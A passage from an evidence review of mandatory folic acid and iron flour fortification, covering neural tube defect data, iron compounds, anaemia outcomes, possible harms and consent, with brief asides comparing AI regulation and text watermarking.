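Neither condition held. Kancherla, Pachón and colleagues (2020), in *The Fallacy of Using Administrative Data*, objected that the rates were modelled estimates, intended to give policymakers a rough idea of the burden in countries without registries. One of these critics worked for the Food Fortification Initiative, so they were not neutral. But Westmark and Murphy (2020) agreed on this point in *Reply to “The Fallacy of Using Administrative Data”*, confirming that most of the figures came from published estimates by Blencowe and colleagues. They answered that no other public data existed for many countries.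 The estimates are still unsuitable for this test. If a model fills in a country's rate from data on other places, the result cannot show what effect that country's own flour has had.

The uncertainty is greatest in Africa. Estimates for 2015, cited in *Lethal Neural Tube Defects*, put the rate in sub-Saharan Africa at 14.2 per 10,000. *Magnitude and determinants of neural tube defect in Africa* combined 29 studies from across the continent and found a rate of 50.7 per 10,000. The higher figure may be inflated, because hospitals that publish such studies often receive the most difficult pregnancies. Even so, a more than threefold gap between estimates makes comparisons that depend on small differences between countries unreliable.

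The two groups of countries were also concentrated in different regions. Quinn and colleagues found that by 2023 mandates were in force in 25 African countries and only one European country. Europe's estimated rate in 2015 was 9.6, well below Africa's. Comparing countries with and without mandates therefore partly compares Africa and Latin America with Europe. A mandate could prevent many cases in an African country and still leave its rate above that of a European country without one.

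There is a hint of this in Murphy and Westmark's own division of countries by social spending. In the fifth of countries that spent the largest share, the average rate was 8.9 with fortification and 11.7 without. In the next fifth, it was 10.9 and 12.5. Neither difference was statistically significant, and in the middle fifth the fortifying countries had significantly higher rates. The results are too inconsistent to support either side, so they don't clearly show that fortification does nothing.

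### Did the study measure coverage?

The original comparison did not account for how many people ate fortified food. Murphy and Westmark used the concentration of folic acid listed for each country and acknowledged that it was a declared level. A country where most mills ignored the law counted as fortified, just like one where every mill complied.

In their reply, Westmark and Murphy repeated the analysis with 33 countries where calculated coverage was at least 91%. They again reported a very weak correlation between folic acid intake and neural tube defects, with a regression coefficient of −0.0075. This answers part of the criticism, but all 33 countries fortified their grain, so the analysis lost the unfortified comparison group that was the original study's main advantage.

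The coefficient is the slope of a line, so its size depends on the units and does not measure how strong the correlation is. If intake is in micrograms a day, as in the dataset behind it, a slope of −0.0075 means that 200 more micrograms a day go with 1.5 fewer cases per 10,000 births, which would be a modest but worthwhile difference. The slope in the original study, −1.07 for each part per million of folic acid in wheat flour, would imply about two fewer cases at the average concentration. The data are too poor for either slope to be good evidence that fortification works, but a small coefficient does not show that it fails.

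Other comparisons between countries have found large differences. Using published studies from 75 countries, Quinn and colleagues found average rates of 4.2 per 10,000 under mandates, 7.6 under voluntary fortification and 9.7 with neither. Murphy and Westmark themselves cite a meta-analysis in which spina bifida was about 30% less common in regions with mandates than in those with voluntary fortification.

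Quinn and colleagues' figures have limitations too. Their average of 4.2 cases per 10,000 is lower than the 5 to 6 that Crider and colleagues thought folic acid could achieve, so some of the studies probably missed cases. Their comparison also has the same problem with region, since most of the data under mandates cannot come from Europe. Still, it shows that Murphy and Westmark's null result depends on which data are used.

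### Can a survey of 4,783 people detect so rare a defect?

Westmark also argues that the American rate never fell. Among white Americans it was 7.3 per 10,000 before the mandate, and Westmark reports the same rate for a mostly white group of 4,783 people in the national health survey of 2007–12.

The survey was too small to measure the rate by counting cases. Even if each of the 4,783 people represented one birth, a rate of 7.3 per 10,000 would mean three or four cases. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2 to 20 per 10,000, yet Westmark gives a range of only 5.5 to 9.4.

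The narrow range makes sense if the figure is a prediction. Westmark's source appears to be a 2018 modelling paper by Crider and colleagues on red-cell folate and "predicted neural tube defect risk". If so, the 7.3 figure comes from applying a risk curve to folate levels in blood samples. The curve assumes that more folate means fewer defects, so the figure cannot be evidence that folate made no difference.

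Westmark also cites a March of Dimes estimate of 3,000 affected births a year, or 8.3 per 10,000. This is higher than the earlier figure of 7.3, but that figure covers only white mothers, while the March of Dimes estimate covers all mothers. The nearest comparable rate before the mandate is 10.7. Because figures can cover different populations, the best test is to follow the same registries over time, as Williams and colleagues did.

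The evidence as a whole supports the conclusion that the mandates reduced neural tube defects. Rates fell soon after mandates began in countries with different economies, and the largest falls were often where rates had been highest. Blood folate rose as the mandates took effect, and trials had already shown that folic acid prevents these defects. The size of the effect is less certain. A reduction of a quarter to a half is plausible where women previously had little folate, but supplements, changes in recording and earlier trends probably contributed to some of the observed falls.

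### What a stronger study would look like

A randomised trial could assign whole regions to fortified or ordinary flour. To reliably detect a fall from 10 to 8 cases per 10,000, researchers would need about 350,000 births in each group, and more if rates varied between regions. Half the women would also have to go without a vitamin already known to prevent serious defects, and few ethics committees would accept that.

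Westmark suggests comparing Americans who eat the ordinary fortified diet with people who avoid folic acid by choice, and following their health through laboratory results in national databases. This would be easier to organise, but people who avoid fortified food are likely to differ in income, diet and medical history, which would bring back the confounding that the proposal is meant to solve.

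It is better to count cases, including terminations, month by month for several years before and after a mandate, both in the population it covers and in a similar one that does not start fortifying at the same time. If the rate drops only in the population with the mandate, a general trend cannot be the reason. Regular blood tests would show whether folate rose first, and a survey of pregnant women would show whether they had started taking more supplements.

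Australia and New Zealand accidentally came close to providing such a comparison. According to Thurston and colleagues, the two countries jointly approved mandatory fortification in 2007. Australia went ahead in 2009, but the New Zealand government withdrew at the last minute after industry lobbying and did not approve a mandate again until 2021. These neighbouring countries with similar health systems therefore had different policies for more than a decade. Researchers can also compare Hispanic mothers in the American states that now require folic acid in corn masa flour with those in states without such a law.

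### Measuring the result in Britain

The UK will have no unfortified region to use for comparison, because all four nations are introducing mandatory fortification together. Researchers could compare Northern Ireland with the Republic of Ireland, which has so far only proposed a mandate. But bread and flour cross the border, and Northern Ireland has too few births for the comparison to give a quick answer. Any UK evaluation will therefore rely mainly on another before-and-after study.

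The mandate could still provide a good before-and-after comparison. The government expects about 200 fewer cases a year, and Mayer and colleagues put the yearly total at 1,043. Two yearly totals of that size would rarely differ by more than about 85 cases by chance, so even one year of complete records could be enough to distinguish a fall of 200 from random variation. The national diet survey already provides a baseline for blood folate.

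Most millers began adding folic acid during 2025, so a comparison that treats the whole period before December 2026 as unfortified would include exposed pregnancies in the baseline and make the mandate look less effective. The cleanest baseline would end with babies conceived in 2024.

Researchers will also need to record whether women took supplements. If supplement use before pregnancy keeps falling, as it has recently, it will raise the number of neural tube defects while the fortified flour lowers it. A comparison of totals could then show a fall of less than 200 even if the flour prevented as many cases as the government predicted.

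## Iron in the same flour and its weaker results

Many countries that require folic acid in flour also require iron, and mills usually add both from the same premix. The results for iron are much less certain. *Risk Factors for Anemia and Micronutrient Deficiencies among Women of Reproductive Age* reports that women in Uzbekistan who ate fortified flour were less likely than other women to be deficient in folate, but no less likely to be deficient in iron or to have anaemia, a shortage of haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood. The survey compared women who ate the flour with women who did not, so low coverage (only about a third of Uzbek households had fortified flour) cannot explain why the results for folate and iron differed.

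Iron is the hardest micronutrient to add to food, according to *Ensuring the Efficacious Iron Fortification of Foods* (Hurrell, 2022). The forms the body absorbs best tend to spoil the food, and those that leave it unchanged are harder to absorb.

### Which iron goes into the flour

Folic acid is a single chemical, but a legal requirement for "iron" can cover several. The body can only absorb iron that dissolves during digestion. Ferrous sulphate, the standard against which researchers measure other compounds, dissolves easily in water but can turn flour rancid in hot, humid storage. Ferrous fumarate hardly dissolves in water, so it affects the flour less, but it does dissolve in stomach acid, so adults absorb it about as well as sulphate. Young children may absorb less of it. In a Senegalese study that Hurrell cites, mothers absorbed iron from fumarate in bread 91% as well as iron from sulphate,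 while children aged two to six absorbed it 64% as well.

Elemental iron powders are particles of the metal itself. They are cheap and hardly affect the flour, but only part of the powder dissolves in the stomach. Electrolytic iron is the only one the WHO recommends. The most expensive option is NaFeEDTA, in which iron is bound to a molecule called EDTA. EDTA helps the body absorb iron despite phytic acid, a substance in cereal bran that blocks absorption.

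The figures in the table come from Hurrell (2021), *Iron Fortification Practices and Implications for Iron Addition to Salt*. The WHO recommends these doses for white flour where people eat 150 to 300 grams of it a day. The last column is the price of the iron multiplied by the dose, with ferrous sulphate set at 1.

| Compound | Absorption compared with ferrous sulphate | Price per mg of iron | Dose (mg of iron per kg of flour) | Cost at that dose |
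|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrous sulphate | Same | 1 | 30 | 1 |
| Ferrous fumarate | About the same in adults | 1.9 | 30 | 1.9 |
| Electrolytic iron | About half | 0.4 | 60 | 0.8 |
| NaFeEDTA | Same, or 2 to 4 times as high with phytic acid | 13 | 20 | 8.7 |

NaFeEDTA is almost nine times as expensive as ferrous sulphate, even though mills need less of it. It makes the complete WHO premix, which also contains zinc and vitamins, about three times as expensive. But it is the only compound the WHO recommends for wholegrain flour, which is rich in phytic acid. One study found that people absorbed six times as much iron from white rolls as from wholegrain ones.

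### How a mill can obey the law without effect

Suppose a law requires 30 milligrams of iron per kilogram of flour and does not name a compound. A woman who eats 200 grams of flour a day gets 6 milligrams of added iron, whichever compound the mill chooses. If she absorbs 10% of the iron in ferrous sulphate, her body gains 0.6 milligrams. It would gain about 0.3 milligrams from electrolytic iron, and even less from the worst powders. A test for total iron would give the same result for every compound, so a mill that used iron powder would pass inspection, save money and have flour that keeps better.

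Feeding trials confirm that the iron compound can matter more than the amount. *Flour fortification with iron, folic acid, vitamin B12, vitamin A, and zinc* (Hurrell, Ranum and colleagues, 2010) describes a trial in which young Kuwaiti women ate fortified biscuits for five and a half months. Iron levels improved in the women who got 7.1 milligrams a day as coated ferrous sulphate, but not in those who got 14.3 milligrams as hydrogen-reduced iron, a cheap powder.

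In a nine-month trial in Thailand, women got about 10 milligrams of iron a day in one of three forms. Ferrous sulphate worked best. Electrolytic iron cut the share of women with iron deficiency from 45% to 21%, but hydrogen-reduced iron produced only a small improvement. Earlier tests in rats had suggested that the body absorbs electrolytic and hydrogen-reduced iron about equally well.

A law can therefore require an ingredient without producing the intended effect. For folic acid, it is enough to specify the amount in milligrams, but for iron the law also has to name the compound. An AI law could have the same weakness if it required a safety feature without specifying how well it must work. This comparison is an inference that the iron researchers do not make.

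### Why only nine of 78 programmes looked likely to work

Hurrell and colleagues also checked the world's flour programmes against the trial evidence. They looked for the smallest daily dose of each compound that had improved people's iron levels, and divided it by the amount of flour people ate. For ferrous sulphate the dose was 7.1 milligrams. In a country where people eat an average of 225 grams of flour a day, that gives:

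**7.1 mg ÷ 0.225 kg = 32 mg of iron per kg of flour**

They rounded this to 30. Britain, where people ate about 191 grams of flour a day, required only 16.5.

Hurrell and colleagues reviewed 78 programmes. Of these, 47 did not name an iron compound, and the reviewers understood that mills there were using cheap reduced-iron powders. Another four required or allowed reduced iron. The remaining 27 named a recommended compound, but in 15 of those countries people ate too little flour for it to make a difference nationally. Pakistan and Palestine had set the dose too low, and in China wheat was a staple only in some regions.

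That left nine programmes: Argentina, Chile, Egypt, Iran, Jordan, Lebanon, Syria, Turkmenistan and Uruguay. All of them used ferrous sulphate, except Egypt, which was still planning to. Even these programmes would work only if enough people ate the flour.

The figure of nine is predicted from written standards and average diets, so it could be wrong about individual countries. The American programme is not among the nine, yet Hurrell and colleagues accept that fortified flour helps explain why iron-deficiency anaemia is uncommon among American women. The prediction fits the evidence better in Brazil, where a study found no benefit from fortified flour. *Governments and academic institutions play vital roles in food fortification* attributes that result to the use of reduced iron.

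Standards have improved since 2010, but unevenly. *Review of intervention products for use in the prevention and control* reports that the WHO now strongly recommends iron that the body absorbs well. Hurrell's 2022 article reports that new national programmes no longer use the powders that experts advise against, but that some older ones, including the American programme, still do. In 2019 Keats and colleagues could not compare results by iron compound because many programmes used several compounds or did not specify any. No equally complete recount seems to exist, so it is unclear how many programmes would pass today.

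### What the pooled studies found

Researchers usually identify iron deficiency from low levels of ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Iron deficiency and anaemia can each occur without the other, so the results for each need to be considered separately.

Cochrane's *Does adding iron to wheat flour reduce anaemia and increase iron levels* covers ten trials with 3,319 people in seven countries. Some trials compared flour containing iron with otherwise identical flour, which isolates the effect of the iron. Others compared flour containing iron and other nutrients with plain flour, which is closer to what most mandates require.

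*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the effect of iron-fortified flour* (Sadighi, Nedjat and Rostami, 2019) combined 52 articles on flour. Keats and colleagues looked at large programmes in low- and middle-income countries, including some programmes that fortified soy sauce, fish sauce or milk instead of flour.

| Review and type of evidence | Reduction in anaemia (95% interval) | Reduction in iron deficiency (95% interval) |
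|---|---|---|
| Cochrane: iron against the same flour without iron | 27% (3% to 45%) | 54% (from an 80% reduction to a 4% increase) |
| Cochrane: iron and other nutrients against plain flour | 23% (from a 59% reduction to a 46% increase) | 27% (1% to 46%) |
| Sadighi and colleagues: controlled trials | 8.1 percentage points (4.4 to 11.7) | 12.0 percentage points (5.1 to 18.9) |
| Sadighi and colleagues: before-and-after comparisons | 6.7 percentage points (3.6 to 9.8) | 10.4 percentage points (6.5 to 14.3) |
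| Keats and colleagues: large programmes | 34% (26% to 41%) | 58% (44% to 68%) |

In every row, the estimated effect is larger on iron deficiency than on anaemia. Cochrane's estimates are the least precise, and it rated the certainty of the evidence as moderate for only one of the four, the 27% reduction in iron deficiency. Sadighi and colleagues' two rows are not independent, because their before-and-after analysis also included the treated groups from the controlled trials.

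Keats and colleagues found the largest proportional reductions, but mostly from before-and-after surveys, which cannot rule out other causes. An earlier paper, *Evidence of the effectiveness of flour fortification programs on iron status*, reviewed 13 national programmes. According to NutraIngredients' *Evidence of iron-fortified flour reducing anaemia is limited* (2015), the review found limited evidence that anaemia fell and more consistent evidence that fewer women had low ferritin.

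Two studies compared countries that fortified with countries that did not. *Anemia among Women of Reproductive Age* covered 12 countries with flour programmes and 32 without, and found that women's odds of anaemia fell by 2.4% for each year of fortification, or about 22% over ten years if that rate continued. *Impacts of Food Fortification on Micronutrient Intake and Nutritional Status of Women* used data on 90,797 women in nine African countries, and found that the odds of anaemia fell by 27% in countries with mandates, relative to those without. Countries that adopt mandates may also be improving health care, which could explain part of both results.

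*Review of intervention products for use in the prevention and control* reports that the type of iron made no difference in the trials behind Cochrane's 27% reduction in anaemia. This does not fit the argument that the compound is decisive, but five trials were too few to compare compounds reliably, and they measured anaemia, which responds less clearly to iron than ferritin does. The Kuwaiti and Thai trials are better evidence on this question because they tested the compounds side by side.

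### Why anaemia is a poor measure of an iron mandate

Iron deficiency causes about half of anaemia cases worldwide, according to Hurrell's 2021 article. In poorer countries with widespread infections, the estimated share is 37% among women and 25% among children. Malaria, hookworm, sickle-cell disease and vitamin shortages also cause anaemia, and iron in flour does not treat them.

Suppose 40% of women in such a country have anaemia, and iron deficiency causes 37% of those cases. A perfect iron programme would lower the rate to about 25%. If the programme reached only a third of women, as in Uzbekistan, the rate would fall to about 35%. A survey could easily miss that change, or a bad malaria season could cancel it out, even if the iron worked for every woman who received it.

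Measuring anaemia can also make an iron programme look better than it is, because fortified flour often contains folic acid too. Yoo and colleagues found that folic acid supplements reduced the risk of anaemia due to folate deficiency by 79% in pregnant women. Folic acid may therefore explain part of the 34% reduction in anaemia that Keats and colleagues found. If iron deficiency causes half of all anaemia, a 58% fall in iron deficiency should reduce anaemia by about 29%, which is within their margin of error. If it causes 37%, the expected reduction is about 21%, which is outside that margin.

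Ferritin is a better measure than anaemia of whether the iron worked. *Iron, Zinc, Folate, and Vitamin B-12 Status Increased among Women and Children* compared surveys taken in two Cameroonian cities two years before fortified flour arrived and one year after. Ferritin rose in both women and children. Anaemia fell from 46.7% to 39.1% among women but did not change among children, so someone looking only at children's anaemia might have concluded that the iron did nothing. Mills were supposed to add 60 milligrams of iron per kilogram of flour, as ferrous fumarate, but the flour's total iron averaged only 46 milligrams per kilogram.

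Even ferritin is harder to interpret when people have infections, because inflammation raises it and can hide a shortage of iron. Inflammation also makes the body absorb less iron from food. Hurrell's 2022 article concludes that where infections are common, controlling them and providing clean water and sanitation would improve people's iron levels more than fortified food would. In those places, the benefit of a mandate could be small even if it specified the right compound and dose and every mill complied.

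### What happened when Denmark and Sweden stopped

From 1954 to 1987, Denmark required mills to add 30 milligrams of carbonyl iron, another elemental powder, to each kilogram of flour, according to *Iron status in Danish women, 1984-1994* (2003). Sweden stopped adding carbonyl iron to flour around the beginning of 1995. Hurrell and colleagues report that both countries stopped partly because of concern that the extra iron might harm people who did not need it.

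Removing the iron from flour had little visible effect in Denmark. *Iron status in Danes 1994* (Milman, Byg and Ovesen, 2000) found that iron deficiency and iron-deficiency anaemia were as common among women in 1994 as in 1984. *Iron status in Danes updated 1994* (Milman, Ovesen and Byg) found the same for iron-deficiency anaemia in men. Iron overload became more common in both groups after fortification ended, so fortification cannot have caused the increase.

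The iron may still have been useful despite these results. Danish women's median iron intake fell from 12 to 9 milligrams a day, but Danes were also eating more meat, which contains easily absorbed iron, and less dairy food, which hinders absorption. Those changes could have hidden the effect of removing iron from flour. Hurrell and colleagues also point out that ferritin fell among Danish blood donors, who need more iron than most people.

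The Swedish evidence suggests that some people did lose out. Among students aged 15 and 16 tested in Gothenburg schools, the share of girls with iron deficiency rose from 37% in 1994 to 45% in 2000, according to *Dietary habits, nutrient intake and biomarkers for folate, vitamin D, iodine*. If about half the students tested were girls, a rise that large is unlikely to be due to chance. But the girls in 2000 reported eating less of the kind of iron found in meat, which fortification does not supply, so the change in the flour may explain only part of the rise.

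In a smaller Swedish study that followed 66 girls from 1993 to 1999, the girls' ferritin rose. But they aged from 15 to 21 over that period, and teenagers need extra iron while they grow, so the rise is weak evidence that ending fortification was harmless.

Both countries had removed a powder that the body absorbs only about half as well as ferrous sulphate, so their experience is a poor guide to what would happen if Chile, for example, stopped fortifying. Moroccan children responded much more clearly to iron-fortified salt. According to Hurrell's 2021 article, iron-deficiency anaemia fell from over 30% to under 10% while they ate the salt. Fifteen months after they went back to ordinary iodized salt, it had returned to 33%.

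## Possible harms and the question of consent

Denmark and Sweden stopped adding iron to flour partly because of concern for people who did not need it. The same concern applies to folic acid. Williams and colleagues estimated that the American mandate prevents 1,326 affected pregnancies a year. In a country of roughly 300 million people, that is one case prevented each year for about every 226,000 people exposed. Westmark, who opposes mandates, puts the number exposed per case lower, at about 100,000.

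Even a rare harm could therefore matter. If fortified flour caused a serious illness in one person in 100,000 each year, about 3,000 Americans would fall ill, more than twice the number of pregnancies protected. Few studies are large enough to detect such a small risk, so large risks are much easier to rule out than small ones.

### Hidden vitamin B12 deficiency

The body needs vitamin B12 to recycle folate. Without it, folate gets stuck in a form that cells cannot use to make DNA, which causes anaemia with abnormally large red cells. Folic acid enters the cycle at a different point, so a high dose can cure the anaemia. But B12 deficiency also damages nerves, and folic acid does not prevent that. If the anaemia disappears, a doctor may miss the deficiency until the damage is permanent.

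This has happened to patients on high doses. According to *Update on folic acid* (2017), a review by Britain's Scientific Advisory Committee on Nutrition, much of the evidence comes from small groups of older people who took more than 1 milligram a day. Below that dose there are only a few case reports, with mixed results.

The upper limit of 1 milligram a day for adults comes from the same kind of evidence. To set it, American advisers took 5 milligrams, the lowest dose at which they judged that patients' nerve symptoms had progressed, and divided it by five as a safety margin, according to *Scientific opinion on the tolerable upper intake level for folate* (Turck, Bohn and colleagues, 2023), a review for the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA).

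If fortified flour hid B12 deficiency, the share of people with low B12 but no anaemia should rise after a mandate. SACN cites three North American studies that found no rise and one that did. The share could also rise without any delayed diagnoses, because some people with low B12 have anaemia caused by a lack of folate, which folic acid cures. This makes the three negative results more reassuring and the positive one harder to interpret.

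The Food Fortification Initiative's *Folic Acid Fortification Safety Advocacy Brief* (2025) goes further and treats such results as confirmation that fortification does not mask B12 deficiency. That conclusion is too strong, because blood tests for the deficiency are unreliable and experts have not agreed on how to define it.

Some researchers also suspect that folic acid directly worsens nerve damage in people with low B12. In some surveys, older people with low B12 and high folate did worse on tests of memory and thinking, while high folate went with better results among people whose B12 was normal. A study of 171 people aged 60 or over looked at a gene variant that hinders the transport of B12. Among those who consumed at least 800 micrograms of folate a day, the odds of nerve damage were about three times as high in people with two copies of the variant as in people with none. The 95%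 confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 9.64, so the true effect could be negligible or very large.

Trials of folic acid have found no consistent effect on older people's mental abilities, but almost all of them lasted less than a year and none focused on people with low B12. High doses of folic acid are known to mask B12 deficiency, but harm from the doses in flour is unproven. The remaining doubt is mainly about older people who lack B12 and also take folic acid supplements.

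### Cancer

Folate could plausibly prevent cancer or promote it. Cells that lack folate make errors when they copy their DNA, and some of those errors can lead to cancer. But tumours also need folate to grow, so extra folic acid might make existing ones grow faster.

Two publications in 2007 brought this concern to governments' attention. Mason and colleagues noted that colorectal cancer rates rose temporarily in the United States and Canada at about the time fortification began. Cole and colleagues reported a trial in people who had already had adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous, and raised the possibility that folic acid encouraged new ones.

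The North American trend is weak evidence of harm. Cancer usually takes years to develop, so a rise that began almost at once could only have come from existing tumours. More screening can also increase the number of recorded cases. The Food Fortification Initiative cites a study that found the long-term decline in colorectal cancer continued after the mandate.

Randomised trials are a better test. In 2013, Vollset and colleagues pooled the results of trials, most of them designed to study other diseases. The table shows their results, as SACN reports them, beside two other kinds of evidence. The gene studies compare people with and without two copies of a common variant that lowers red-cell folate by about 16%. People inherit the variant at random, so their diet and habits should not distort the comparison.

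| Cancer | Trials of folic acid tablets (cases) | People with high blood folate | People whose genes lower their folate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate | No significant effect (656) | Higher risk | Lower risk |
| Colorectal | No significant effect (429) | No clear difference | Lower risk |
| Breast | No significant effect (297) | No difference | Higher risk |
| All cancers | No significant effect (3,713) | Not reviewed | Higher risk |

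The median dose in the trials was 2 milligrams of folic acid a day, the amount in 800 grams of British flour. At that dose, a large effect should have been visible if it appeared within the few years that the trials lasted. For all cancers together, Turck and colleagues report a 6% higher risk with folic acid, with a confidence interval from 1% lower to 13% higher. The trials therefore do not rule out a small increase in risk, and they cannot show what happens after decades of exposure.

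Prostate cancer is the least settled case, because the blood and gene studies both link higher folate to more cancer. *Folate and Its Impact on Cancer Risk* compares three pooled analyses. One found a 24% higher risk of prostate cancer with supplements, and the other two found no significant effect.

The largest recent review is more reassuring about other cancers. *Folate and global health umbrella review series, part 2* (Yoo, Montazeri and colleagues, 2026) examined 168 links between folate and cancer. In all but four, people with more folate had less cancer, and three of the four exceptions concerned the prostate. Yoo and colleagues rated all four exceptions as weak evidence and called for more research on the prostate. But many of the favourable results concern natural folate in food. People who eat plenty of vegetables may have less cancer for other reasons, so these results are little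 help in judging the folic acid in white flour.

Expert bodies reach similar conclusions about folic acid and cancer, though their tone differs. *Folate*, a 2023 review for the Nordic dietary guidelines, calls the link unresolved. SACN found the evidence on prostate and colorectal cancer inconclusive, but did not consider this a reason to withdraw its support for a mandate. In 2009 it had advised people over 50 and anyone who had had an adenoma to avoid supplements with more than 200 micrograms of folic acid.

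### Unmetabolised folic acid

The body has to convert folic acid before it can use it, but the enzyme that does this works slowly, so some folic acid enters the blood unchanged. Critics fear that this unmetabolised folic acid has effects of its own, such as occupying the receptors that carry natural folate into the brain.

According to SACN, more than 95% of Americans tested in 2007–08 and 2011–12 had detectable unmetabolized folic acid in their serum, where it made up about 4% of the folate. In Britain, before the mandate, about two-thirds of adults had a detectable amount, and it typically made up 2% to 3% of their folate. In a trial with only 20 people, it appeared in those taking 400 micrograms a day but not in those taking 100 or 200. Another study found that it reached 15% of plasma folate in people taking 5 milligrams a day.

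Unmetabolised folic acid is found even in people who have fasted, so its presence does not by itself show that someone has eaten too much folic acid. It made up a similar share of total folate in fasting Americans and Britons, although Americans consume considerably more folic acid. SACN suggests that the body may produce some of it from natural folate.

Very few studies have looked for health effects of unmetabolised folic acid. Hu, Juan and Sahyoun (2016), in *Intake and Biomarkers of Folate and Risk of Cancer Morbidity*, followed about 1,400 Americans aged 57 or over for a median of 6.3 years after the mandate. They found no link between unmetabolised folic acid and cancer overall, but only about 125 people developed cancer, too few to reveal a modest effect. Another study found lower scores on mental tests among people who had both low B12 and detectable folic acid, but it tested everyone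 only once, so it cannot show which came first. SACN concluded that there was too little evidence to say whether unmetabolised folic acid is harmful.

### Intakes above the upper limit

Children reach their limits for folic acid sooner than adults do. The table gives the European limits, which EFSA kept in 2023, and the amount of British flour a child would have to eat to reach each one with no other source of folic acid.

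| Age | Upper limit (µg a day) | British flour needed to reach it (g a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 200 | 80 |
| 4–6 | 300 | 120 |
| 7–10 | 400 | 160 |
| 11–14 | 600 | 240 |
| 15–17 | 800 | 320 |
| Adults | 1,000 | 400 |

Regulators had no reports of harm in children, so they calculated the children's limits from the adult one by body weight. For ages one to three, the American limit is 300 micrograms and the European limit is 200, although both are based on the same adult figure. A toddler who exceeds either limit has a smaller safety margin, but no study has shown that the child is in danger.

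Folate levels in American children have risen. Westmark cites an average serum level of about 61 nmol/L in children under 12 in 2011–12, compared with a typical range of 11 to 48 before fortification. Yet 20% of American girls aged 14 to 18 had too little folate in their red blood cells. A single fortification level for flour leaves some people with more folate than they need and others with less.

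High folic acid intakes among adults come mostly from supplements. SACN therefore supported a mandate only with limits on voluntary fortification and clear guidance on supplements. The model that Food Standards Scotland commissioned suggested that a mandate with these controls could reduce both the number of people who get too much folic acid and the number who get too little.

In 2015 SACN told ministers that its cautious advice might have lowered young women's folate further, because some companies had followed it and cut back on voluntary fortification while the mandate was still not in place. The UK government's guidance now describes the British mandate as an addition to voluntary fortification and mentions no new limit on what companies add voluntarily.

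### The 2026 suggestions about autism and dementia

Westmark suggests that folic acid in flour may be contributing to autism, Alzheimer's disease and obesity, all of which have become more common in the United States since the 1990s. Autism now affects 1 in 31 American eight-year-olds, and Alzheimer's disease 1 in 9 people aged 65 or over. Westmark presents the link to folic acid as a hypothesis that needs testing.

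The parallel trends barely support the idea, because many other things changed over the same years, including how doctors diagnose autism and how long people live. Westmark rejects before-and-after comparisons as proof that mandates prevent neural tube defects. The same objection is stronger here, because no trial has shown that folic acid causes either condition.

For dementia, there is direct evidence against the hypothesis. Studies that followed people over time generally found that those with more folate had the same or a lower risk of dementia. Westmark cites research linking autism to both too little and too much folic acid, which could mean that the ideal amount lies in between or that the studies are inconsistent. Yoo and colleagues found 79 reviews on folate and neuropsychiatric conditions and planned a separate report on them.

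Folic acid in pregnancy may have lasting biological effects. Westmark describes a follow-up of a Scottish trial from the 1960s, in which pregnant women took 0.2 or 5 milligrams a day or a placebo. Forty-seven years later, researchers found differences in the chemical tags on the DNA of the women's children. These tags help control which genes are active. This is a good reason to keep studying children, but such differences are not an illness.

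### Fortifying food without consent

A doctor normally needs a patient's agreement before giving treatment. Opponents of mandates argue that a government should not give an active substance to millions of people without asking them, especially when most have nothing to gain. The people who run any risk are also often not the ones who benefit. For example, an older man with undiagnosed B12 deficiency may face a risk from folic acid, but he cannot have a pregnancy affected by a neural tube defect. Westmark's version of the argument relies partly on harms that researchers have not established, but the objection about consent would remain even if folic acid were safe.

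Supporters can reply that leaving flour unfortified also imposes a risk on people who did not choose it. A woman who does not know she is pregnant cannot decide to protect the embryo. Relying on advice also mainly protects women who are older and better off. According to SACN, only 6% of British women under 20 took folic acid before pregnancy, compared with 40% of those aged 35 to 39. In a 2002 survey, 43% of mothers in the most deprived areas were likely to eat or take more folate, compared with 70% in the least deprived.

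Westmark would instead test women's folate, give supplements to those who need them and improve the diets of poorer women. Testing would spare everyone else the added vitamin. But a clinic would have to see each woman before she conceived, so testing would miss many of the unplanned pregnancies that advice also misses. Better diets would help with far more than folate, though no government can bring them about quickly.

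How much the lack of consent matters depends on how easily people can avoid folic acid. Westmark says that Americans cannot opt out, but also that they can avoid fortified grain by eating a gluten-free diet, which is expensive and inconvenient. Avoiding folic acid is easier in Britain, where people can buy wholemeal bread and labels must list folic acid even when the flour is an ingredient in another food. A few people have a medical reason to avoid it, because it can interact with certain medicines. People who eat in schools, hospitals or care homes have much less choice.

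A cheap, clearly labelled unfortified alternative meets the most practical part of the objection, though it does not amount to consent. The British mandate, which does not cover every kind of flour, is therefore easier to defend than one that does. Users who never asked for a text watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in an AI system's choice of words, could raise a similar objection, although the nutrition critics do not draw this comparison.

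Public consultation offers a different kind of consent, given by the population as a whole. Suzanne Crowe, an Irish children's doctor, argues for it in The Journal's *Public health interventions will only work when the public gets a say*. Ireland began adding fluoride to drinking water in 1964 without consulting the public, and Crowe notes that some people still object. A consultation can reveal problems that experts have missed and make a policy more legitimate, but people who opposed fortification must still eat the fortified flour or avoid it.

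### How governments have decided

Britain initially rejected mandatory folic acid fortification. SACN's *Folate and Disease Prevention Report* records that the Food Standards Agency advised against it in 2002 because of the risk to older people with B12 deficiency and the loss of consumer choice. By 2019, when the Department of Health and Social Care and the devolved governments consulted the public, two decades of North American data had made the concern about B12 deficiency less serious, but more data could not settle the objection about consumer choice because it was a question of values.

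New Zealand withdrew from its planned mandate in 2009 and approved one in 2021. Between those decisions, an expert panel reviewed the risks for *The Health Benefits and Risks*, published by the country's national academy, Royal Society Te Apārangi. The panel discussed cancer at length, including the genetic evidence on prostate and colorectal cancer, and unanimously concluded that the benefits of fortifying packaged bread outweighed any potential harm. It gave weight to ensuring that Māori and other disadvantaged people benefited.

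Most of continental Europe has declined to require folic acid. Cancer was a concern there too, and EFSA and Sweden's food agency held a scientific meeting about it in 2009. But a government that doesn't require folic acid has not necessarily found it unsafe. EFSA's 2023 review found too little evidence to conclude that folate causes cancer, and European companies may still add folic acid voluntarily.

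Ireland has been considering whether to require folic acid fortification for more than twenty years. NutraIngredients' *Ireland aiming to boost public awareness of folic acid* (2005) describes a consultation on three options: fortifying bread flour, fortifying all flour, or encouraging companies to fortify by letting them advertise the health benefit. No mandate followed. According to the Medical Independent, the previous government wanted to examine eating habits and supply chains first, and noted that most of Ireland's flour comes from the UK. In September 2023, senior clinicians in the Irish health service told the chief medical officer that a country's failure to fortify food is "a tragedy".

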